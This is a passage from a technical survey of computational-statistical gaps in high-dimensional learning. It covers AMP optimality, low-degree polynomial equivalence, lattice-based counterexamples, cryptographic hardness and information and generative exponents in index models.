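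Celentano and colleagues answered this by moving the problem to an infinite tree. The tree alternates between weights and examples, with each example linked to d weights and each weight to n examples, as in the original problem but without loops. Message passing on the tree follows the same state evolution as AMP. After t iterations, the estimate of a weight uses only data within 2t − 1 links of it, so its error is at least that of the best possible estimator that uses this neighbourhood, however long that takes to compute. On a tree, belief propagation computes the best estimator exactly. The hard part of the proof is showing that this estimator's error converges to mmse(τ²ₜ) as n and d grow, which requires showing that the messages become normally distributed.

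Montanari and Wu found a proof that does not need the tree. They rewrite the AMP algorithm so that, for each weight, its iterates behave like separate noisy readings

αₛ wᵢ + Zₛ, for s = 1, …, t

where the Zₛ are independent standard normal variables. The strengths αₛ depend on the algorithm (they are unrelated to the sample ratio α). Readings of the same number with independent noise can be merged into one reading without losing information, and the squared strength of the merged reading is α₁² + … + αₜ². The best algorithm is the one that makes this sum largest.

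An induction shows that GAMP does. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the strength of the next reading is limited by the quality of the best estimate from the existing readings, minus the part that earlier iterations have already used. In the linear regression example, the best possible sum is 0.80 after one iteration, 1.24 after two and 1.44 after three, so the new information per iteration falls from 0.80 to 0.44 to 0.20.

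### Sparse teachers

Sparse phase retrieval motivated the work of Celentano and colleagues. In this problem, the labels are noisy values of |z|, and only s of the d weights are non-zero. On the order of s log(d/s) examples contain enough information to find the weights. When they wrote, the convergence guarantees for practical algorithms without a good starting point required on the order of s² log d. Ignoring constants, these formulas give 460 and 92,000 examples for d = 10,000 and s = 100.

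They studied the case in which s is a fixed fraction of d. The threshold for first-order methods is then α_c from the previous section, which does not depend on sparsity. With little noise, it is close to 1/2, or 5,000 examples for d = 10,000. Below it, a first-order method whose starting vector has a small correlation c with the teacher reaches a correlation of at most a constant times c after any fixed number of iterations.

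A first-order method needs more than 460 examples, but the theorem does not show that it needs 92,000. A spectral estimate already correlates with the teacher above α_c, so the older guarantees require more examples than necessary at this level of sparsity, at least for partial recovery. This limit does not determine whether s² is the right scale when s is a vanishing fraction of d.

The barrier applies only to getting close to the weights. Celentano and colleagues cite a proof by Mahdi Soltanolkotabi that a first-order method starting close enough to the weights recovers them from about s log(d/s) examples.

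Sparse principal component analysis has no labels. Each example is normal noise with variance 1 in every direction, plus extra variance R² along one hidden direction with only s non-zero entries. Ordinary principal component analysis takes the leading eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, which correlates with the hidden direction once α > 1/R⁴, or n > 4d when R² = 0.5. Celentano and colleagues proved that below this threshold every first-order method also fails, unless it starts with substantial information about the direction. Here too, about s log(d/s) examples would be enough for an optimal learner, but known efficient algorithms need about s².

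Knowing about the sparsity doesn't help when the overlap is tiny, because every entry of the estimate is then almost pure noise and the best function of it is nearly linear. The iteration is therefore close to ordinary power iteration, which computes the leading eigenvector. A function that shrinks small entries becomes useful once the estimate clearly separates the non-zero entries from the rest.

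### Iteration counts that grow with the problem

The theorem holds for a fixed number of iterations as n and d go to infinity. If the labels ignore the sign of z and the weights have mean zero, GAMP stays at q = 0 in this limit, even from a random start, as an earlier section explained. The theorem then implies that no first-order method without a hint learns anything in a fixed number of iterations, even with a hundred examples per weight.

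This explains why Celentano and colleagues gave their methods a weak hint in the sparse problems. Montanari and Wu used a spectral estimate, which AMP theory treats like a hint independent of the data. The number of iterations needed to compute that estimate from a random start grows with log d, so a fixed number isn't enough here either.

AMP does not need the hint if it runs for order log n iterations, as the phase-retrieval result of Chen and colleagues in the previous section showed. Its early iterations approximately compute the best spectral estimate, so it needs no separate spectral step. They also proved that, between the thresholds 1/2 and 1.13, AMP remains at its partial estimate for about n^(1/3) iterations, which suggests that running it longer does not help. The exact bound is n^(1/3) divided by a constant times the 20th power of log n. Even with a constant of 1, n would have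 to exceed 10^150 for the bound to reach a single iteration, so the theorem describes the limit of large n and not any real run.

Their result covers only AMP. They leave open how many samples other first-order methods need to succeed from a random start. Neither theorem therefore covers gradient descent with log d or more iterations, although nothing suggests that it would beat AMP.

A limit theorem does not specify how large d must be for its result to be accurate on a finite problem. In *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling*, Reeves (2025) compared the iterates of any first-order method on normal data with a simpler random process that has normal noise and follows state evolution. If the method's functions have bounded slopes, the distance between the two exceeds C√r with probability at most 2e^(−r). The constant C depends on the number of iterations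 and the slopes, but not on the dimension.

For r = 3, the distance is below 1.7C with about 90 per cent probability. Over 10,000 entries, this is a typical deviation of 0.017C per entry. Earlier results for functions this general showed only that the deviation per entry goes to zero, not how fast.

Reeves's bound holds when the number of iterations grows more slowly than log d. An iteration can multiply small deviations by a constant factor, so after order log d iterations they may be as large as the iterates themselves. Reeves showed that in some settings this limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. Escaping from a random start takes order log d iterations, just beyond the limit. Reeves's result also describes the path of a given method and is not itself a lower bound on the error.

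Mini-batch training belongs to the class if every batch is a fixed fraction of the training set. Each example gets a random list of the steps that use it, and the row functions set its contribution to zero in all other steps. Ten passes with batches of a tenth of the data then take 100 iterations for any n. But with batches of 32, a single pass over a million examples takes 31,250 steps, and this number grows with n.

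Two recent papers describe training with such small batches exactly in high dimension. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) replaces the steps with a continuous random process that approximates them, and covers generalised linear models and two-layer networks. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) treats the discrete steps directly, for batches that are a vanishing fraction of the data. In the limit, the weighted sum of each example follows a random process with jumps. These results predict the error of a particular training run, but they do not prove that small-batch training can't do better than AMP.

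### Polynomials in place of iterations

Low-degree estimators, a different class of algorithms, lead to the same barrier. They estimate each unknown with a polynomial of degree at most D in the entries of the data matrix. The coefficients may depend on the prior and the problem size, but not on the data. The polynomial can multiply any entries together, so it is not limited to matrix multiplications and row functions.

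Theorists have compared these estimators with AMP in a simpler problem than regression. The learner sees a symmetric d × d matrix

Y = θθᵀ/√d + noise

and has to estimate the vector θ, whose entries are independent draws from a known prior. The noise entries are standard normal. For some priors, this problem has a hard phase too. Montanari and Wein (2022), in *Equivalence of Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials in Rank-One Matrix Estimation*, proved that if the prior has a non-zero mean, no polynomial of constant degree has a lower error than AMP in the limit, and that such polynomials come arbitrarily close to AMP's error.

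The proof represents each product of matrix entries as a network, in which the entry Yⱼₖ is a link between nodes j and k. One could estimate θ₁ by adding up the products Y₁ⱼYⱼₖ over all j and k. Each product is a path of two links starting at node 1, and it contains a signal of order 1/d because each link contributes a factor 1/√d. The total signal from the d² products is therefore of order d. Their noise is nearly independent, so it adds up to order √(d²) = d, the same size as the signal.

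For triangles, Y₁ⱼYⱼₖYₖ₁, the noise is still of order d, but the third link reduces the signal to order √d. With d = 10,000, the signal is about a hundredth of the noise. For any shape, each node summed over multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √d, and each link divides it by √d. A tree has as many links as nodes other than the starting one, so its signal stays comparable to the noise. Each additional link that closes a loop divides the ratio by √d, so only trees matter in the limit. AMP computes sums over trees efficiently, one layer at a time, and by the optimality theorem for first-order methods, no combination of these sums does better.

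A constant degree is a strong restriction, and two papers from the autumn of 2026 relaxed it. *Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (Li, 2026) allowed the degree to grow with d, but more slowly than d^(1/60), again for priors with a non-zero mean. This growth is still very slow, since d^(1/60) reaches 2 only when d is about 10^18.

*Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (Fu, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where n is the dimension d, proves the bound for every degree that grows more slowly than d. The theorem also covers priors with mean zero, for which the polynomials need a degree of order log d to match AMP. It requires AMP's fixed point to be stable, which is true for almost every signal strength. The range of degrees can hardly be larger, because for bounded priors and almost all signal strengths, polynomials whose degree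 is a large enough multiple of d come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal error.

One example is a prior under which 95 per cent of the entries are zero and the rest are plus or minus a constant. AMP does no better than a guess made without data until the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1. Its error then falls slightly before dropping abruptly at 1.0027, whereas the Bayes-optimal error drops at a lower ratio. Between those two ratios, every polynomial of degree well below d has an error at least as high as AMP's.

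This result also covers some first-order methods whose iteration count grows with d. If the row functions are polynomials of degree k, the estimate after t iterations is a polynomial in the data of degree roughly kᵗ. The theorem therefore applies for up to a small multiple of log d iterations, or up to nearly d iterations if the functions are linear.

A common heuristic equates polynomials of degree D with algorithms whose running time is about d^D. If it holds here, beating AMP would take time almost exponential in d. Fu and colleagues note that the heuristic fails for some problems, but they consider this matrix problem among the most likely to satisfy it. None of the three theorems covers generalised linear models such as the perceptron, where the lower bound for first-order methods remains the main proven result.

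Low-degree polynomials and AMP do not always achieve the same error either. If the learner sees a noisy array with three or more indices instead of a matrix, the polynomials achieve lower errors than AMP. Montanari and Wein explain that AMP has to be modified in this problem to account for correlations between several unknowns at once.

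## Can any other efficient algorithm get through the hard phase?

For random inputs and under the conditions given earlier, GAMP and every other first-order method that runs for a fixed number of iterations provably stop short of the Bayes-optimal risk in the hard phase. Many researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better, meaning none whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The conjecture is false for some problems without noise, where Gaussian elimination or lattice reduction gets through the hard phase. It is open for the noisy versions of the problems in the earlier sections.

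### What the conjecture claims

In *Fundamental Barriers to High-Dimensional Regression with Convex Penalties*, Celentano and Montanari (2019) consider linear regression with normal inputs, normal noise and independent weights drawn from a known prior. They conjecture that, in the proportional limit, AMP with the Bayes-optimal functions "achieves the minimum mean square estimation error among all polynomial-time algorithms". They add that the idea comes from statistical physics and had appeared informally several times before.

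The conjecture that no efficient algorithm can get through the hard phase is a long way from being proved. In the ±1 perceptron above α_IT, checking a proposed weight vector against the labels takes almost no time. If P equalled NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check would also be quick to solve, and a fast algorithm would find the teacher. Proving the conjecture for this problem would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP would not be enough to prove the conjecture, because it concerns the worst instances of a problem and the training sets here are random. Fu and colleagues give this mismatch as one reason why the conjecture is still hard to prove.

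The evidence for it therefore consists of classes of algorithms that fail.

### Methods that do no better than AMP

Minimising a convex training loss is an obvious candidate, because it can be done in polynomial time even when the number of steps grows with d, a case that the theorem on first-order methods does not cover. Celentano and Montanari prove that minimising squared loss plus a convex penalty never beats AMP if the penalty treats all weights alike and meets a technical condition, which they verify for several common families of penalties.

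In one simulation with 2,000 weights and 740 noiseless examples, 70 per cent of the weights were 0, 15 per cent were 0.2 and 15 per cent were 1, up to a common scale. AMP recovered all the weights in 495 of 500 trials. The convex method, which used the tightest convex version of the constraint on the weights, never recovered them all. Its median squared error was 17 per cent of the error of a guess made without data.

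In the hard phase, the part of the posterior where AMP stops is what physicists call glassy, meaning that it consists of exponentially many separate clusters. AMP's equations ignore these clusters, so physicists had reason to hope that an algorithm that accounts for them would do better. In random constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to find values that satisfy many random conditions at once, survey propagation accounts for such clusters and outperforms belief propagation.

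Antenucci, Franz and colleagues (2018), in *On the glassy nature of the hard phase in inference problems*, examined whether the same idea works when there is a hidden signal. Their signal is a vector with 92 per cent of its entries equal to 0 and the rest ±1, and the learner sees a noisy matrix of products of these entries. Their algorithm has a parameter s that describes the clusters, and s = 1 gives ordinary AMP. At every noise level they tried, the error was lowest at s = 1. This surprised them, because ordinary AMP describes the metastable states wrongly and still recovers the signal better than versions that describe them more accurately.

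Such clusters do obstruct algorithms that move from one candidate to the next, such as Monte Carlo sampling, simulated annealing (which accepts fewer bad changes as it slowly lowers a temperature) and Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise).

Antenucci and colleagues found that the clusters persist slightly beyond the algorithmic threshold, so samplers may fail on problems that AMP already solves. According to Gamarnik and colleagues, an earlier numerical study of community detection was wrong to suggest that Monte Carlo sampling does as well as message passing. They also note that Langevin dynamics does considerably worse than AMP on phase retrieval and on a combined matrix and tensor problem.

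Part of this picture is rigorous. Gamarnik and colleagues describe the overlap gap property of some optimisation problems, in which any two nearly optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. An algorithm whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly cannot cross this gap, so it cannot get close to the optimum. This rules out Langevin dynamics, low-degree polynomials, shallow Boolean circuits and one family of quantum algorithms. But the theorem they state concerns problems without a hidden teacher, and the argument does not apply to algorithms whose output changes abruptly with the data, which include the known counterexamples to the conjecture.

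### Parity equations

In the planted XOR problem, the teacher is a string of d bits, and each example gives the sum of a few of them modulo 2. The problem has the usual kind of hard phase, in which message passing fails, but Gaussian elimination solves it in polynomial time. For three bits a, b and c, the examples might be a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + b + c = 0. Adding the first and last equations gives c = 1, so b = 0 and a = 1.

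The method fails if some labels are wrong, because adding equations also adds their errors. If one label in a hundred is wrong, the sum of 100 equations is wrong 43 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. One could instead repeatedly draw d equations at random until all the equations in a batch are correct. With 1,000 bits, about one batch in 23,000 is error-free, so this is still feasible. With 10,000 bits, fewer than one batch in 10^43 is error-free, which makes the approach impractical.

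According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely believe that learning parities on d bits stays hard even when the error rate falls as 1/√d, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 bits.

### How lattice reduction recovers the signs

The other counterexample is phase retrieval without noise, where the label is |z|. With dense normal weights, GAMP needs about 1.128 examples per weight to recover the teacher. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, prove that a polynomial-time method needs only d + 1 examples, which eliminates the hard phase. Alexandr Andoni and co-workers had found a very similar method in 2017. With d examples, each of the 2^d ways to choose the labels' signs gives a weight vector that fits the labels, so identifying the true choice takes one more example.

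The method uses the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. LLL finds short vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors.

In an example with two weights and three inputs, the teacher is (1.3, −0.7) and the inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.7, 0.9). Leaving out the factor 1/√d, the weighted sums are 1.3, −0.7 and 1.58. The learner is given only their absolute values, 1.3, 0.7 and 1.58, and has to find the signs s₁, s₂ and s₃.

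Three inputs in two dimensions always satisfy a linear relation. Here, 1.7 times the first plus 0.9 times the second minus the third is zero. The same combination of the weighted sums must then be zero too:

2.21 s₁ + 0.63 s₂ − 1.58 s₃ = 0

The teacher's weights have dropped out, and the only unknowns are whole numbers. For any whole numbers m₁, m₂ and m₃, form the vector

(K × (2.21 m₁ + 0.63 m₂ − 1.58 m₃), m₁, m₂, m₃), with K = 100,000

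These vectors form a lattice. The true signs 1, −1, 1 give (0, 1, −1, 1), which has length 1.7. Any whole-number combination that doesn't satisfy the equation is off by at least 0.01, so the first entry of its vector is at least 1,000 in size. Other whole-number combinations satisfy the equation exactly, but except for multiples of the true signs, their vectors are all longer than 160.

LLL may not find the shortest vector, but for a lattice built from k vectors, its result is at most 2^(k/2) times as long as the shortest. Here that allows a length of up to 4.9. Only multiples of the true vector are that short, so LLL must return the signs. Linear algebra then gives the weights (1.3, −0.7) or their negatives, which fit the labels equally well.

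With 100 weights, there are about 10^30 sign patterns to try, but LLL runs in polynomial time. It is still slow, with a running time that Song and colleagues quote as order d⁶ times the cube of the logarithm of the largest basis vector's length. With 1,000 weights, d⁶ alone is 10^18, whereas one GAMP iteration takes about two million multiplications.

### Why a little noise defeats it

Now suppose that the labels are off by up to 0.01, so that the learner sees 1.31, 0.70 and 1.57. The equation becomes

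2.227 s₁ + 0.63 s₂ − 1.57 s₃ = 0

The true signs leave a remainder of 0.027 instead of zero, and their lattice vector has length 2,700. The whole numbers 10, 12 and 19 happen to satisfy the equation exactly, and their vector has length 25. LLL returns an accidental solution like this one, which contains no information about the signs.

In this example, lowering K to 100 makes the true signs give the shortest vector again. This doesn't work with many weights, because LLL can return a vector about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. Its entries can then be that large too, and there are roughly 2^(d²/2) combinations of whole numbers of that size. Some of these come within about 2^(−d²/2) of zero by chance, so the noise has to be smaller than that for the true signs to stand out. For 100 weights, the limit is about 10^(−1,500).

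By this count, rounding the labels to double precision (53 binary digits) adds too much noise to recover more than about ten weights. In practice, LLL often does better than its guarantee, which would raise this number somewhat. Song and colleagues prove that the method works for noise up to e^(−(d log d)³), an even stricter condition.

The reliance on exact digits is clearest in linear regression. In 2018, Ilias Zadik and David Gamarnik showed that LLL recovers any number of rational weights from a single noiseless example. For the 2,000 weights in Celentano and Montanari's simulation, one label would be enough instead of 740, but by the count above the learner would need to know that label to around two million binary digits. Taken literally, Celentano and Montanari's conjecture also covers noise of variance zero, and it is false in that case.

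The method does not apply to every noiseless problem. It does not work for the ±1 perceptron, because a sign label gives an inequality instead of the equation that LLL needs. It also needs more examples than weights, because otherwise the inputs satisfy no linear relation. In phase retrieval with half the weights equal to zero, the hard phase lies between 0.5 and 0.90 examples per weight, so the method does not work there.

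It can also be hard to tell whether a problem is noiseless. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) studies points in d dimensions whose coordinate along one hidden direction is exactly +1 or −1, with normal noise in every other direction. The best earlier polynomial-time methods needed about d² points, and lower bounds for low-degree polynomials suggested that this was necessary. LLL needs only d + 1. The data are noisy, but the noise leaves one exact relation intact. Zadik and colleagues expect the method to break down if the ±1 values are even slightly blurred.

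### Evidence that noisy problems are hard

Because of these examples, Gamarnik and colleagues suggest a narrower conjecture, that AMP may be the best polynomial-time algorithm among those that tolerate noise, or among those whose running time is proportional to the size of the data. Both versions exclude LLL and Gaussian elimination.

The strongest support for the importance of noise comes from cryptography. Song and colleagues study a teacher with the label cos(2πγ x·w), where w has length 1 and the frequency γ is at least 2√d. They add an error of at most β to each label and ask when a learner can do noticeably better than always guessing the average label. The answer depends on the size of β:

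| Label error β | What is possible |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nothing, because the errors can erase every label |
| A small constant | A search that takes exponential time succeeds, with a number of examples of order d log(γ/β) |
| 1/d, 1/d² or any fixed power | No polynomial-time method succeeds if a standard lattice problem is hard |
| e^(−√d), for example | Song and colleagues conjecture that the problem is still hard |
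| Below e^(−(d log d)³) | LLL succeeds with d + 1 examples |

The lattice problem is to find a vector at most a fixed power of d times as long as the shortest one. LLL only guarantees a factor of 2^(d/2). Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the belief that no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer, achieves the smaller factor.

The proof uses a problem called continuous learning with errors. The learner gets inputs x, each labeled with the fractional part of γ x·w + noise, and has to tell them from inputs with completely random labels. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and co-workers had shown that a fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast quantum algorithm for the lattice problem.

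Song and colleagues take such data, multiply each label by 2π and apply the cosine. Adding a whole number to a label would not change the result, so the missing whole numbers do not matter, and the data become a valid training set for the cosine teacher, with slightly wrong labels. They run the supposed fast learner on this set. If the data have a hidden direction, the learner predicts new labels better than the average label does, which no learner can do if the labels are random. Comparing the learner's error with the error from predicting the average would therefore solve continuous learning with errors.

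This result is stronger than one about a class of algorithms because it covers every polynomial-time method and any polynomial number of examples. It also shows that noise alone can make a solvable problem hard. But the proof needs a periodic label rule whose frequency grows with d, so it does not cover the perceptron, phase retrieval or linear regression, where the rule stays the same as d grows. Song and colleagues say that extending it to non-periodic label rules is challenging.

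### Weaker signals than AMP can detect

AMP also loses to other algorithms when the signal is a tensor. Suppose the learner sees a three-way array

Yᵢⱼₖ = λ uᵢuⱼuₖ + noise

where u has d entries of ±1 and the noise has variance 1. If v is a random vector of ±1s, u·v is about √d in size. An AMP step, leaving out the memory term, sums Yᵢⱼₖvⱼvₖ over j and k. The signal in the result is λ(u·v)²uᵢ, which is about λd in size. The noise is a sum of d² terms and has size d. The new estimate therefore has a correlation of about λ with u, compared with 1/√d before. AMP makes progress only if λ is larger than about 1/√d.

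Gamarnik and colleagues put the threshold for the best known efficient algorithms at about d^(−3/4) and the information-theoretic threshold at about 1/d. For d = 10,000, AMP needs λ of about 0.01, the best known efficient algorithms need about 0.001, and the optimal learner needs about 0.0001.

They do not count this against the conjecture, which they restrict to signals of the size at which the optimal learner starts to succeed, here a constant divided by d. At that size, AMP and all other known efficient algorithms fail. The restriction is consistent with the proportional limit, where both thresholds are constants. But for tensors it excludes the signal sizes at which efficient learning becomes possible, and AMP gives the wrong answer there.

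### Noise does not always make a problem hard

In 2018, Samuel Hopkins proposed a general conjecture that makes the idea of noise precise. It concerns the task of telling data with a hidden structure from pure noise. Hopkins conjectured that if the structure is symmetric and no low-degree polynomial can detect it, then no polynomial-time algorithm can detect it once a fixed fraction of the data has been replaced by random values. The replacement is meant to rule out methods like Gaussian elimination.

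*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproves this conjecture. It constructs random networks with N vertices in which every set of links up to a power of log N in size is distributed exactly like independent coin tosses. Low-degree polynomials therefore cannot distinguish these networks from completely random ones. A fast test can, even after a small fixed fraction of the links has been randomly reset.

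The test is a form of Gaussian elimination. In Mao's networks, each vertex has a hidden string of bits, and its links to a few chosen "anchor" vertices are low-degree polynomials of those bits, modulo 2. Products of a few such polynomials still have fairly low degree, so they all belong to a vector space of low dimension. For each of about √N other vertices, the test lists the products of that vertex's links to the anchors in a column. There are more columns than the space has dimensions, so the columns are linearly dependent, whereas in a random network they are almost certainly independent.

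The dependence survives noise because each column relies on very few links. Suppose there are a million vertices and 60 anchors, and one link in a hundred is reset. Each column then stays intact with probability 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent, so about 550 of the 1,000 columns remain. Elimination on noisy parity equations, by contrast, needs d correct equations at once.

Mao worked out the construction in discussions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later used GPT-6 to make the test faster. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had replied that the approach Mao proposed at the time could not work.

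Other results had already weakened the conjecture. Rares-Darius Buhai and co-workers refuted a version covering slower algorithms in 2025. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives another problem that an efficient, noise-tolerant algorithm solves, although the conjecture predicts that none can. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) does the same for specially built parity equations with random errors, but these lack the symmetry that Hopkins required. In support of the conjecture, Mao cites a 2026 theorem by Jun-Ting Hsieh and co-workers. It shows that if rearranging the data entries never changes the structure, and low-degree polynomials fail up to a high enough degree, then no test works after noise is added, however slow the test is.

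These results don't give an algorithm that beats AMP on a noisy perceptron or regression problem. Mao's networks come from error-correcting codes, and nobody has found comparable algebraic structure in data with independent random inputs. But showing that a problem is symmetric and noisy and that low-degree polynomials fail on it is no longer enough to conclude that no efficient algorithm can solve it. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise, and leaves open how to define that structure.

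Fu and colleagues, writing after Mao's result, still trust the low-degree prediction for noisy matrices, except at the exact signal strengths where AMP's error jumps. At those points, a tiny amount of extra noise changes the error considerably, and they take no position on whether the problem is hard.

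## What makes the gap wide or narrow?

In every problem in the earlier table of thresholds, α_AMP is less than twice α_IT. Other label rules have far wider gaps. For some, the ratio α_AMP/α_IT grows as the labels get noisier or as the teacher gets more hidden units, and for a few it grows with the dimension d. Theorists can predict which case applies from a few averages of the label rule over a normal variable.

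Researchers studying this gap work mostly with index models. In a single-index model, the label depends on the input only through one weighted sum z, as in the generalised linear models above. A multi-index model has several such sums, z₁ to z_p, each with its own hidden weight vector. In what follows, the inputs are normal, the hidden directions are uniformly random and the learner knows the label rule.

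Most of the results concern weak recovery, which means finding an estimate whose correlation with the teacher stays above zero as d grows. Weak recovery does not guarantee good prediction. In the ±1 perceptron, GAMP achieves weak recovery at any α, yet the problem still has a hard phase. However, the widest known gaps occur where weak recovery itself is hard.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

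The Hermite polynomials are He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. If z is a standard normal variable, the product of two different ones averages to zero, and the square of He_k averages to k!. Any label rule with finite variance is a weighted sum of these polynomials plus a constant.

The Hermite polynomials He_k are useful because, when a student's weighted sum has only a small correlation m with the teacher's, the product of He_k of one sum and He_k of the other averages to k! × m^k. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. A He₁ component in the label rule therefore gives a signal proportional to 0.01, a He₂ component 0.0001 and a He₃ component 0.000001. The lowest component present determines how strongly training pulls the student towards the teacher.

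The degree ℓ of this lowest component is the information exponent. It is 1 for tanh(z), 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. Bruna and Hsu (2025) explain its effect on gradient methods in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*. The gradient towards the teacher has size m^(ℓ−1), which is d^(−(ℓ−1)/2) at the start, and the random error from using n examples is about √(d/n). The gradient is therefore larger than the error once n exceeds d^ℓ.

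Gérard Ben Arous and co-workers sharpened this estimate for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. This method needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples if ℓ is above 2, about d log d if ℓ = 2 and about d if ℓ = 1. Smoothing the loss function lowers the requirement to d^(ℓ/2). For z³ − 3z and d = 10,000, the method needs about 100 million examples without smoothing and one million with it. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only a fixed multiple of d, whatever ℓ is.

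### What changing the labels can do

The d^(ℓ/2) limit applies to algorithms that use the labels y only through averages of y times a function of x. Gradient descent on squared loss with fresh data is one of these, because its gradient is (prediction − y) times a function of x. The limit does not cover a learner that transforms the labels first.

In the earlier example, y = z³ − 3z, the average of y × z is zero, so the average of the vectors y × x gives no information about the teacher. With cubed labels, the average of y³ × z is E[z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324, so the average of y³ × x points along the teacher's weights. Cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

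*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, k is the smallest degree for which the average of He_k(z), given the label, is not always zero. For polynomial rules, k is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026).

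No transformation removes the barrier set by k. Damian and colleagues prove that algorithms based on statistical queries, which access the data only through approximate averages of functions of x and y, need about d^(k/2) examples to run in polynomial time, and they give an efficient algorithm that succeeds with about that many. An optimal learner needs only order d examples, so if k is above 2, the gap grows without limit as d grows. They extend the lower bound to all polynomial-time algorithms under the low-degree conjecture, but Mao's counterexample, described in the previous section, weakens the case for that extension.

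*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives an example with k = 4, the label z² exp(−z²). Every label comes from two possible values of u = z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, each value has a probability proportional to 1/|u − 1|, so the average of u − 1 is proportional to −1 + 1 = 0. The average of z² is therefore 1 for every label. Odd powers of z average to 0 for every label because the label is an even function of z. The fourth Hermite polynomial is the first one whose average depends on the label.

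| Label rule | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples needed, each used once in gradient descent | Examples needed with the best label transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | 1 | order d | any fixed multiple of d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | order d² | any fixed multiple of d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | order d log d | more than d/2 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | order d³ | a large enough multiple of d |
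| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | order d³ | order d² |

The last row depends on an exact cancellation. If the rule is z² exp(−1.1z²) instead, the average of u − 1 is no longer zero, k falls to 2, and a sample size proportional to d is enough, although the constant is large. Damian and colleagues construct smooth rules with any generative exponent, but in single-index models such rules generally need this kind of tuning.

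### Why reusing data has the same effect

Ordinary training uses each example many times, and this by itself transforms the labels. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues explain how in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). When one hidden unit with activation σ is trained on squared loss from an output near zero, example j adds a multiple of yⱼ σ′(hⱼ) xⱼ to the weights, where hⱼ is the unit's weighted sum for that example. If the second step uses the same example, hⱼ has shifted by an amount proportional to yⱼ σ′(hⱼ), because xⱼ has a large inner product with itself.

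The second step then multiplies yⱼ by σ′ at the shifted value, which depends on yⱼ, so the product is a non-linear function of the label with terms such as yⱼ². For z³ − 3z, the yⱼ³ term has the correlation with the teacher that yⱼ alone lacks. With fresh examples at every step, the student's weighted sum depends on the new label only through what the weights have already learned, so the gradient does not transform the label in this way.

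Dandi and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the activation, two gradient steps on one batch of size proportional to d are enough for weak recovery whenever a polynomial transformation of the labels would reveal the direction. This disproved a conjecture that reusing a batch could lower the required sample size no further than d^(ℓ/2). In their simulations for z³ − 3z, with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000, a network trained by gradient descent on a single batch correlated with the teacher after two steps. A network trained on a new batch of the same size at every step learned nothing, although it used more data.

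If the rule is even, neither reusing the data nor transforming the labels works in a fixed number of steps. Any function of an even label is even in z, so its product with z averages to zero. In the simulations, gradient descent on z⁴ − 6z² + 3 learned nothing with either method.

### Symmetry and the minimum sample size

For single-index models, the exponents depend mostly on whether z and −z give the same label. If they don't, GAMP typically has a positive overlap with the teacher at any α > 0. If they do, no first-order method learns anything until α passes the threshold derived earlier, α_c = 1/E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

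Multi-index models have more possible symmetries. In *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024) classify the hidden directions by how GAMP learns them. It learns trivial directions in one iteration at any α. To learn easy directions, it needs a weak hint to start from and α above a finite threshold, which Troiani and colleagues compute exactly. For hard directions, no fixed α is enough on its own.

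Two parity rules illustrate the difference. If the label is sign(z₁z₂), it is independent of each of z₁ and z₂, but z₁z₂ averages 2/π when the label is +1 and −2/π when it is −1. Both directions are easy, with α_c = π²/4 ≈ 2.47. If the label is sign(z₁z₂z₃), any two of z₁, z₂ and z₃ are still independent normal variables given the label. Averages over only one or two of them are therefore the same for both labels, and α_c is infinite. Unlike z² exp(−z²), this rule is hard without tuning its constants.

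A hard direction can become learnable if the label also depends on an easier one. Suppose the label is z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃). On its own, the label gives information about z₁² but not about z₂ or z₃. Once a learner has found the first direction, it can estimate z₁ for each example and work out the sign of z₂z₃, which reduces the problem to the easy parity. Troiani and colleagues call rules that GAMP can learn in such stages grand staircase functions. This class is much larger than the class that gradient descent learns using each example once, because GAMP can transform the labels at every stage.

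### Starting without a hint

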